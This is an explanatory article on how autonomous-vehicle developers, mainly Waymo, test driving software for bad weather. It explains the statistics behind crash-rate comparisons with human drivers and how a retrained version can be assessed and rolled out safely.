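The announcement contains demonstrations but no accuracy figures. Waymo doesn't report how closely the generated lidar data match real lidar data in snow, or how often its driving software makes the same mistakes in a generated scene as in a real one. It doesn't mention radar, the sensor that works best in fog. It also doesn't mention tyre grip, and a model trained on video can learn what an icy road looks like without learning how far a car slides on it.

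Other developers have similar tools. Wayve's GAIA-2 and Tesla's neural simulator generate camera video, and Nvidia offers its Cosmos models for other companies to adapt. Mobileye has introduced two tools for rare cases, Meteor and Genario, according to Ride AI's *BYD Will Pay You If Its ADAS Crashes*. The lidar data that Waymo's simulator generates is useful for a car that depends on lidar, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate than the others. To compare the simulators fairly, someone would have to reproduce the same real snowstorm in each one and run the same driving software through all of them.

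### How Waymo prepares for winter

Waymo's winter programme combines simulation with driving in real snow. The company first classifies conditions, including icy streets, ploughed roads, tyre tracks through snow, light dustings, falling snow and slush. These conditions pose different dangers. A ploughed road may have good grip but snowbanks that hide pedestrians, while an icy road may be clearly visible but very slippery.

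Next, Waymo collects driving data in these conditions. It has driven tens of thousands of snowy miles in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. If the total were 60,000 miles, divided equally among six conditions, each would have 10,000 miles and, at the average US crash rate, about 0.02 crashes. The miles are useful for training and for checking a simulator, but there are too few to show that crashes in slush are rare.

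On closed courses, engineers can make the car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. These runs could also supply measurements that the simulator needs, such as stopping distances on ice. Waymo mentions a snow chamber in a picture caption but doesn't describe the tests it ran there.

Simulation extends testing to places and seasons without snow. Waymo gives the example of New Orleans, which had a snowfall in early 2025 that the company calls a once-in-100-years event. No fleet could plan to collect data on snow that rare, but a simulator can add it to the city's streets in any season.

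Finally, Waymo says it opens service once the system has passed its safety process, under guidelines for when the cars may operate in local conditions. It doesn't publish those guidelines, the number of closed-course runs, the failure rates or the scores the software has to reach. The order of the steps makes sense, but outsiders can't tell how demanding any of them is.

### Shared blind spots and the gap to the real road

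The main objection to this testing is that a simulator contains only what its makers built into it or what it learned from training data. It may have the same gaps as the driving software. Waymo's driving software and simulator, for instance, share a foundation model. If the training data rarely included cyclists hidden by spray, the simulator may generate cyclists who are clearly visible in the rain. The driving software would then detect them all and pass the test.

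Waymo's partial reply is that Genie 3 learned from videos that the fleet did not record, so its gaps should differ from those in the fleet's data. This argument is reasonable for how a flooded street looks, but weaker for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no lidar data.

A stronger reply is to measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same software through the same situations in both. Testers have to compare the results case by case, because equal totals can hide different failures. Suppose a car fails to stop in 12 of 100 approaches to a dummy in real fog, and also in 12 of 100 simulated copies of those approaches. If only three of the failures occur in the same approaches, the simulator has reproduced the failure rate but missed nine of the 12 real failures.

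*Closing Sim2Real Gaps* describes tests that alternated between simulation, a real car among virtual road users, and fully real driving, though they focused on vehicle control, not weather. In the first round, the car had too little time before a possible collision for 6.7 seconds among virtual road users and 3.6 seconds in fully real driving. Both figures were zero by the tenth round, after the researchers had made the control more cautious and the simulated car more accurate. They had also noticed harsh acceleration and steering only when they drove the real car.

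*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulators for wet roads, one that models tyres, suspension and the car's weight, and one that uses a much simpler model of motion. Software trained with the full physics succeeded 99.5% of the time in the simple simulator, but software trained in the simple simulator succeeded only 47.3% of the time with the full physics. The gap between simulation and a real road could be larger or smaller, but the result is a reason not to test winter driving in a simulator that leaves out the tyres.

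The full physics has its own problems with grip. For "hard rain", SceneFactory uses a friction coefficient of about 0.001, a hundredth of the lowest value that NIST gives for ice. With that coefficient, a car at 50 km/h would need almost 10 kilometres to stop. The software sets the value so low because it calculates that the tyres are floating on the water at that speed, but it keeps the same value as the car slows, when real tyres would touch the road again. Grip is also the same everywhere in a scene, so the simulator can't represent an icy patch on a bridge.

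Zhu and colleagues report that giving the driving software information about the water and road surface made it safer. The average deceleration a vehicle would need to avoid a crash at its most dangerous moment fell from 58.7 to 27.8 m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt can manage only about 7 m/s², so the improved software still got into situations where no car could brake hard enough to avoid a crash.

Engineers can check simulated rain and fog more directly with weather halls like the one in Roding, because they can copy the hall's conditions in the simulator. They can't do this for a tornado or a once-in-a-century snowfall, so developers have to extrapolate from milder conditions. Delcore's risk predictor failed at this kind of extrapolation.

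Failures in simulation are easier to use than passes. If the simulated car slides through a junction on ice, engineers can recreate the junction on a closed course and find out within a day whether the real car does the same. They learn little about the real car when the simulated one stops safely in a generated snowstorm that no one has compared with a real one.

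## How much driving it takes to show safety, and what an update does to the count

Testing on public roads avoids a simulator's errors, but serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way to measure their rate. Waymo's cars have now driven enough to show that they are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but not enough to show fewer deaths per mile, or fewer injury crashes in heavy rain or with the newest version of the software.

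### What a record without crashes can show

Suppose a fleet averages *λ* crashes of a given kind per mile, and the risk is the same on every mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without such a crash is e^(−*λn*). A fleet with no crashes may have been lucky, so its true rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a crash-free record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After a million miles without a crash, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 per million miles.

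The 95% means that the method sets the limit too low for at most one fleet in 20. It isn't the probability that a particular fleet is safe, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

### Why deaths take so many miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

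Proving an improvement takes much longer. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the fleet's true rate, the number of miles is

*n* = *λ*((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − *λ*))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false claim to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show it. The distance falls to 5 billion if the developer accepts a 50% chance of missing the improvement, and rises to 215 billion if the improvement is only 5%. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

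The human rate has changed little since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the requirement is 272 million miles without a death, or about 11.2 billion miles to prove a 20% improvement. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the totals to 294 million and 12.1 billion miles. The full-year figure is the better basis for comparison because the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below that year's average.

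These totals depend heavily on the state. In 2025 the estimated rate was 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico, so the death-free distance needed would be about 526 million miles in Massachusetts and 188 million in New Mexico.

Larger improvements should need fewer miles, but the RAND formula becomes unreliable for them. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that it uses a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than people, the formula gives 176 million miles. Human drivers would have only about two deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would fail the 3/*n* test. An exact calculation gives about 570 million miles. (Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend the normal approximation only for more than 30 events, and their 20% example involves about 99.)

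Waymo's fleet is now much bigger than the one RAND imagined. Waymo reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet could cover RAND's 275 million miles in less than 18 months, but 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

The total happens to be almost exactly the 272 million miles that a death-free record would need at the 2025 rate. However, each death raises the requirement:

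| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 705 million |

Waymo doesn't list deaths separately, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of death rates. It points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but not about new kinds that the software might cause.

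### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Less serious crashes are frequent enough to compare directly. Waymo's figures cover Phoenix (92 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). They count crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
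|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |

These approximate intervals are calculated from the published rates and reductions. They assume the human rates are exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The first row has the widest interval because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

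The reduction in injury crashes has been stable as mileage has grown. It was 80% at 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which also cites a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a later peer-reviewed Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

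Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. They then gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's rate also counts crashed vehicles, since it includes each Waymo car in a crash and only Waymo's miles. Comparing it with human crashes per mile would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

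Human drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so the researchers raised the injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. They made no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so the reductions they report for those two are probably too low.

The human crash rate used as the benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate. Human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates ranged only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate was therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles, although its rates in the two cities were fairly close.

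The reduction in crashes also varies by type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with 169 for human drivers, a 48% reduction, perhaps because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind. Head-on crashes that deployed an airbag were too few to show a difference (nine compared with 13).

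### Objections to the comparison

The most useful independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The uncertainty interval for that reduction, which accounts only for chance, is about 59% to 75%.

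The judgement about which crashes were reportable matters a great deal, since the researchers classed only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies that way. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 36%. The 81% reduction in injury crashes should depend less on this judgement and is very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results by city are less consistent. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Part of the difference between the IIHS and Waymo results must come from comparing different kinds of crash. Another part may come from Waymo's weighting by district, which IIHS doesn't mention using.

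IIHS directs most of its criticism at the federal reporting system, which it considers inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Waymo's good record also doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise, a rival driverless service, crashed significantly more often.

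Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one that the insurer Swiss Re made with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, a group that still includes drunk drivers.

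Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo replies convincingly that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments fall by about as much as injuries do. Waymo leaves out crashes that its cars contribute to without touching anyone, for example when one stops abruptly and a following driver swerves into another lane. It does so because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fair, but it could miss one of the main hazards of a car that stops when it is unsure.

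None of these objections is big enough to overturn the result for injuries, because the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to have had no advantage. On surface streets in these five cities, Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show an advantage in injury crashes and airbag deployments, and very probably in serious injuries. There isn't enough data to show whether they have an advantage in deaths or on freeways.

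### Why the average hides the weather

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's driverless total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. If 0.5% of those miles were in heavy rain, a share chosen only for illustration, that would be about 850,000 miles. Even if the cars had no injury crashes over those miles, the upper limit on their injury crash rate in heavy rain would be about 3.5 per million miles, close to the human average for all weather. By June 2026, the same share would be 1.36 million miles, and the limit would be 2.2 if there were still no injury crashes.

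That limit of 2.2 is about ten times the human rate for serious injuries. To bring it down to the human rate of 0.21, the fleet would need to drive 14 million miles in heavy rain without a serious injury, which means driving nearly 3 billion miles in total. At the current pace, that would take well over a decade.

A high crash rate in heavy rain would barely change the average. Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 corresponds to about 183 crashes. If its cars were ten times as dangerous in heavy rain as they are on average, about nine of those crashes would have happened in heavy rain, instead of one. Removing all nine would lower the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.64. Chance alone could move the count between about 157 and 212, so nobody could detect the difference from the total.

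Waymo publishes its crash rates by city, outcome and type of crash, but not by weather. It says that comparing locations accounts for many differences in driving conditions, but not all. None of the five cities gets much snow, so Waymo says that neither its data nor the human benchmark covers snow.

The human data doesn't include mileage by weather either. Police reports often record the weather at a crash, but the mileage estimates are annual averages. Waymo says these averages prevent it from adjusting even for the time of day. Waymo's cars and human drivers may also drive in different weather. If the company suspends rides during the worst storms while people keep driving, the human benchmark includes crashes from hours when no Waymo car was out.

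Developers could fill some of the gap themselves. A fleet's logs record where each car was and when, so matching them with rainfall radar would give the miles driven at each rain rate. Traffic counters could give a rough estimate of the miles human drivers covered in the same hours. The resulting intervals would be wide, but they would at least show an assessor how uncertain the estimates are.

### What an update does to the evidence

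Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software, some of which its cars no longer run. Waymo argues that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that road-safety researchers often combine data on emergency-braking systems from several manufacturers. Combining the miles is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far. The total is less useful for judging a newly installed version, which Waymo does through its release process.

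Suppose a fleet has had three serious-injury crashes in 260 million miles on earlier versions and none in 10 million miles on a new version. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles. Counting all the fleet's miles gives an upper limit on its crash rate of 7.8/270, or 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. But this limit applies to the new version only if the update didn't make the car more dangerous. An assessor can't assume that it didn't, because retraining can make a network worse in conditions it used to handle.

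Counting only the new version's miles avoids the assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says test miles support a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them. Under this rule, the upper limit is 3/10, or 0.30 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate even though the new version has had none. The new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to bring the limit below 0.21.

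A large fleet can reach that figure, but only if it keeps each version long enough. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Only 85,000 of those would be in heavy rain, at the share assumed above. Even with no injury crashes in the rain, the limit would be 35 per million miles, about nine times the human average for all weather. The strict count also treats a trivial fix the same as a new network, which discards a lot of relevant evidence.

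Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. Assessors rarely have good grounds for a complete prior, and a convenient choice can make the software look safer. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), they make only one or two statements that they can defend, then calculate the lowest confidence in the software's safety that any prior consistent with those statements would give. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applied a version of CBI to automated cars.

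Suppose that before the release, an assessor is 90% confident that the new version's rate of serious crashes is no more than 0.05 per million miles. This confidence might come from simulation, track tests and the record of earlier versions. The worst prior that fits the statement puts the 90% at exactly 0.05, and the other 10% just above the human rate of 0.21. After *n* million miles without a serious crash, the confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is

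*C* = *θ*e^(−0.05*n*) / (*θ*e^(−0.05*n*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−0.21*n*))

where *θ* is the initial confidence, here 0.9. With *n* = 10, a car with a rate of 0.05 has a 61% chance of a clean record, and a car with a rate of 0.21 has a 12% chance. *C* is therefore 0.546/(0.546 + 0.012), or about 98%. It would reach 95% after only 4.7 million miles.

If the assessor's initial confidence were 50%, *C* would be 83% after 10 million miles and would reach 95% only after 18 million, which is more than the strict count requires. CBI saves miles only for an assessor who already has good reasons to trust the software. If the initial confidence of 90% came from a simulator with the same blind spots as the driving network, the resulting 98% would be too high.

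A single crash can also sharply reduce confidence. When the record includes crashes, a CBI assessment has to assume a lowest possible crash rate, for instance to allow for mechanical faults. If that rate were 0.001 per million miles and the new version had one serious crash in its first 10 million miles, the assessor's confidence would fall from 98% to about 26%. This is because the worst-case prior now puts the 90% at 0.001, where a crash in that distance would be very unlikely. Most engineers would be less pessimistic after a single crash, and a more detailed prior would reduce the fall.

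The calculation can also include miles driven before an update. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe extensions of CBI that use these miles by assuming the update was an improvement. An assessor might accept that assumption for a corrected speed limit in the map, but it is harder to accept for a retrained network, because whether retraining improved the network is what the assessor is trying to find out.

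A trend across versions, such as human test drivers having to take over less often, doesn't seem enough to show that any single update is safe, because an average improvement over 20 versions doesn't rule out that the 21st is worse. Zhao and colleagues fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's public road tests and concluded that they could help in planning tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes them as unsuitable for safety claims.

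Failure logs also need to record the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned path or intervenes, and show that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Suppose a log lists four failures in 50,000 decisions. The 95% upper limit on missed hazards is about 6 per 100,000 decisions if all four were needless interventions, but about 18 if all four were missed hazards. The researchers' example includes only decisions from one software version in one set of conditions, such as a dry city street by day. Assessors of winter driving would need a separate log like this for each kind of bad weather.

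### Surprises that have not happened yet

Crash counts cover only what has already gone wrong. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the remaining danger may lie in a long tail of surprises that are individually so rare that the developer has never seen them, but so numerous that the cars keep encountering new ones.

Suppose a fleet meets 100 surprises per million miles, and its developer fixes each type for good after seeing it once. If there are 100 types, each occurring once per million miles, the developer will almost certainly have fixed them all after 10 million miles. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles, the developer will have fixed only about 1,000 of them over the same distance, and the fleet will still meet surprises at about 99% of the original rate. The original rate is the same in both cases,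 so it isn't enough to predict how much the fixes will help.

The number of types seen only once does help to distinguish them. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used it in what is now called the Good–Turing estimate. If a developer has sorted *N* events into types, and *N*₁ types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about *N*₁/*N*. With 120 one-off types among 10,000 events, the chance is about 1.2%, so the next 1,000 events should include about 12 new types.

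This works because an event removed at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one to occur. It would be new to the developer only if no other event were of the same type, which is true of 120 of the 10,000.

The estimate rises when the developer sorts events more finely, because more types will then have occurred only once. "Cyclist in rain" may be a common type, for example, while "cyclist hidden by a lorry's spray at dusk" may have occurred once. The estimate also covers only events that the car or a reviewer noticed, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be, since a plastic bag of an unfamiliar shape counts the same as a collapsed bridge.

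Good–Turing also assumes that future events come from the same mixture of conditions as past ones. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 events happened in heavy rain, and ten of those were one-offs. An event in heavy rain then has about a 20% chance of being something new, and any other event has about a 1.1% chance. If a stormy month raises heavy rain's share of events from 0.5% to 10%, the overall chance rises from 1.2% to about 3%. The developer can calculate this in advance because the fleet has already driven in heavy rain. If none of the events happened in snow, the developer can't use the data to estimate the chance for the first snowy day.

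The 3/*n* limit depends on the same assumption. Moving to easier conditions does little to invalidate it, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* includes a way to use the knowledge that a car has moved to a "less stressful" environment. But services often expand into harder conditions. When a service that built its record in Phoenix and Los Angeles opens in a city with icy winters, its old miles still count as evidence about dry streets there, but it starts with almost no miles on ice.

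## Approving a changed version for the road

A new version of driving software has not yet driven in service, so its developer has to look for possible harm before releasing it. For example, a developer whose cars have driven into standing water may retrain its driving network on flooded roads, and must then decide whether to send the new version to the fleet.

### How retraining for floods can change driving elsewhere

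The network uses the same weights for scenes with and without floods, as it does for snowy and dry roads. Suppose one internal value measures how shiny and flat the road ahead looks. It is 0.9 at a flooded underpass and 0.6 on damp asphalt in low sun. The car brakes if this value multiplied by a weight exceeds 2.5. With the old weight of 2, the products are 1.8 and 1.2, so the car drives into the flood. Retraining raises the weight to 5, and the products become 4.5 and 3.0. The car now stops for the flood, but it also brakes on a damp, sunlit motorway. A real network has millions of weights and could learn to tell the two scenes apart, but retraining does not guarantee that it will.

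A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) defines the negative flip rate as the number of such cases divided by the number of test cases. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, measured it during a road-vehicle project, though on a model that classifies internet traffic sessions as harmless or attacks. Retraining on twice as much data raised the model's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test sessions, the retrained model misclassified 784 that the old one had classified correctly. The accuracy figures imply that it also corrected about 3,000 earlier mistakes, or roughly four for every new one.

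*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) finds that the negative flip rate is often about as large as the gain in accuracy. Two training runs can reach the same average error with very different weights, so the resulting networks make mistakes on different examples. Developers can reduce the problem by combining the outputs of several networks or penalising new mistakes during training. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues used such a penalty at Fujitsu to update a network that classifies images of cars without making it worse on one chosen class. This method requires the developer to know in advance which class to protect.

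### Recording the change and finding the hazards

The developer first records every difference between the two versions, including the weights, training data, map format and test software. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *One Verdict Is Not Enough* why the test software belongs on the list. They ran 506 tests on Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, each using a pair of videos in which one shows something physically impossible, and found a fault in their own scoring code. With the model's weights unchanged, fixing the fault raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the results of 11 tests, five of them for the worse.

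They also changed how much of each video the model used as context. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points even though correct tests fell from 228 to 226, because more tests ended without a clear verdict and dropped out of the calculation. If a developer changes the network and the scoring together, it can't tell which change affected the result. It should run the old network with the new scoring before going further.

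Next, the developer lists the hazards that the update could affect. The car might drive into deep water, but it might also brake for a harmless puddle and be hit from behind, swerve round the water into another lane, or stop where the water is still rising. Bloomfield and colleagues raise the less obvious possibility that retraining could remove the camera network's ability to recognise a kind of obstacle that the lidar misses. Both sensors would then fail on the same obstacle, even though the camera network had improved on average. If any hazard on the list has no test, the developer has a reason to stop at this stage.

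### Rerunning old tests and adding new ones

Engineers then test the changed version on the old scenarios, including those with no water in them. In conventional software, they can often skip tests of functions that a change doesn't touch. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), a study of neural networks that process language, explains that they can't do this with such a network, because no one can divide it into separate functions.

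Running every test takes a long time, even for simple systems. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested conventional cruise-control and lane-keeping software on seven simulated vehicles, and the full set of 224 tests took 59 hours. Their method starts with the tests that the old version passed most narrowly. If the car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a test in which it kept 21 metres away runs before one in which it kept 60 metres away.

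This order is useful because it can reveal a reason to stop early, but skipping the later tests is harder to defend. Across five updates, the method saved up to 3.3 hours on average while finding 78.8% of the tests that revealed a failure. For a safety release, that time saving doesn't justify missing the rest. The method also works best when the old margins predict how the new version will behave, and they may not after retraining.

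Passing a test that an earlier version failed doesn't prove that the fault is fixed, because the network may have learned only that one scene. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a single failure, identifies its cause and generates variations that preserve it. If the car drove into a flooded underpass because it mistook reflected street lamps for lane markings, the variations could change the water depth, lighting and traffic but keep the reflections. Engineers can then check whether the fault has gone, weakened or shifted to other conditions.

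Old tests contain only situations someone has already thought of, so developers also search for new ones in which the two versions behave differently. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) does this using rules for how driving should compare between related scenes. For example, a car should not pass a pedestrian faster because visibility is worse. The method searches for scenes in which one version breaks such a rule much more than the other. It needs no record of correct driving, but it finds only side effects that break a rule someone has written.

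To test how the car handles the flood, the developer needs scenes that it kept out of training, with deep water, shallow water and dry roads that look wet. Some should be real, such as a flooded basin on a test track. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that retraining can invalidate earlier evidence that a simulator matches reality. For example, the old network might have recognised water by its colour, which the simulator reproduces well, while the new one might rely on ripples, which the simulator reproduces badly. If the car stops at every simulated flood but enters the real basin, the developer should stop the release and discard the passes from simulation.

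### Comparing the two versions

Some results change by chance, so the developer first has to run the old version twice to measure how often this happens. Bloomfield and colleagues found that their simulator's timing varied between runs, which could change the results even without an update. If the two runs of the old version disagree in 20 of 10,000 scenarios, and the old and new versions disagree in 120, the update probably accounts for most of those 120 disagreements.

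Suppose repeated runs confirm that the new version fixed 60 scenarios and broke 40. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, 60 or more of the 100 changes would be fixes only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably better on this set of tests. Someone still has to review the 40 broken scenarios, because if one is a collision with a pedestrian and the 60 fixes are smoother stops at puddles, the release should not go ahead.

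Average error can't replace this inspection. *DeepTest* (2017) retrained a steering network on images with artificial rain and fog. The network's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images. These averages don't show how many of the original images the network now handles worse.

A changed version may still cause new failures on the road even if the comparison finds none. If it reruns 10,000 scenes without a new failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3 new failures per 10,000 scenes, provided that the scenes are a random sample of those on the road. A fleet that meets 10,000 comparable scenes a day could therefore have up to three new failures every day.

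### Releasing to part of the fleet

The developer can learn more by sending the update to a few cars before the rest. Suppose 100 cars with the new version each drive 150 miles a day for two weeks, a total of 210,000 miles. If the update causes a fault once every 50,000 miles, the chance of seeing it during the trial is about 98%. If the fault occurs once in a million miles, the chance is 19%. If 0.5% of the driving is in heavy rain, as in the earlier illustration, the trial includes about 1,050 miles of heavy rain and perhaps no floods.

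The comparison is fairest if the developer chooses the cars at random and sends both versions to the same streets at the same hours. The developer can then compare hard braking, long stops and requests for remote help, which happen much more often than crashes. A clear rise in any of these is a reason to pause the trial, even if nobody has been hurt. If the trial has covered only two uneventful weeks in a dry month, the developer has reason to extend it, because the cars have hardly used the new behaviour.

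The trial cars should keep the old version in storage so that the developer can restore it quickly, but restoring it also brings back the old fault. If the new version brakes dangerously on damp motorways and the old one drives into floods, the developer has to restrict where the cars go in heavy rain until it has a third version. Updates to software without a neural network can also do harm. Bombarda and colleagues give the example of a recent Jeep update that caused vehicles to lose drive power.

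### What a safety case contains

The developer puts the results into a safety case. In Waymo's, which Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues present in *Building a credible case for safety*, the top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and narrower claims support it. One of the narrower claims in a made-up case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In rain of up to 20 mm per hour, the car can stop before hitting a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. |
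| Argument | The car drives at no more than 50 km/h in such rain, and it detects pedestrians farther away than its stopping distance. |
| Evidence | In a weather hall, the car detected a dummy at 45 metres or more in 300 of 300 approaches. On a wet track, it stopped within 32 metres. |
| Assumption | The friction coefficient is at least 0.4, and rain on the road affects the sensors as rain in the hall does. |

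An assessor can now challenge each part. The 300 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, so "can stop" is too strong without further evidence. At a friction coefficient of 0.25, the car would need about 46 metres and the claim would be false. With this layout, the developer can also see what to retest after updating the network. The braking result still holds because it doesn't depend on the network, but the detection distances came from the old network, so the developer has to repeat those 300 approaches. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls for systematic methods to decide which evidence developers can reuse and which they have to collect again.

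Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the framework of its safety case. It divides the top claim into five: that the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. The flood update belongs mainly under the first claim, but the third covers how Aurora learns of faults and corrects them. Like Waymo's papers, the public framework gives the structure of the argument but omits most of the evidence.

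### Waymo's criteria and their critics

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo reviews before approving a release. Several would apply directly to the flood update. In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in conflicts that other road users start. It also predicts the new release's crash rate per million miles, compares it with a human benchmark, and checks whether the release is worse than earlier ones.

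Another criterion covers improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, which would catch a network that avoids floods by refusing to drive through puddles. A further one covers how often Waymo still discovers new kinds of scenario that could cause severe injury. Favarò and colleagues say that no method is enough alone, and that the risks can't currently all be added into one number. The final decision therefore involves judgement as well as scores.

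The paper gives no pass marks, so an outsider can't easily tell a demanding review from a lenient one. Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but first on what to measure. They add that Waymo has published elsewhere how it sets some of its targets. This is a reasonable argument against setting one number for everyone, but a company could still disclose its own.

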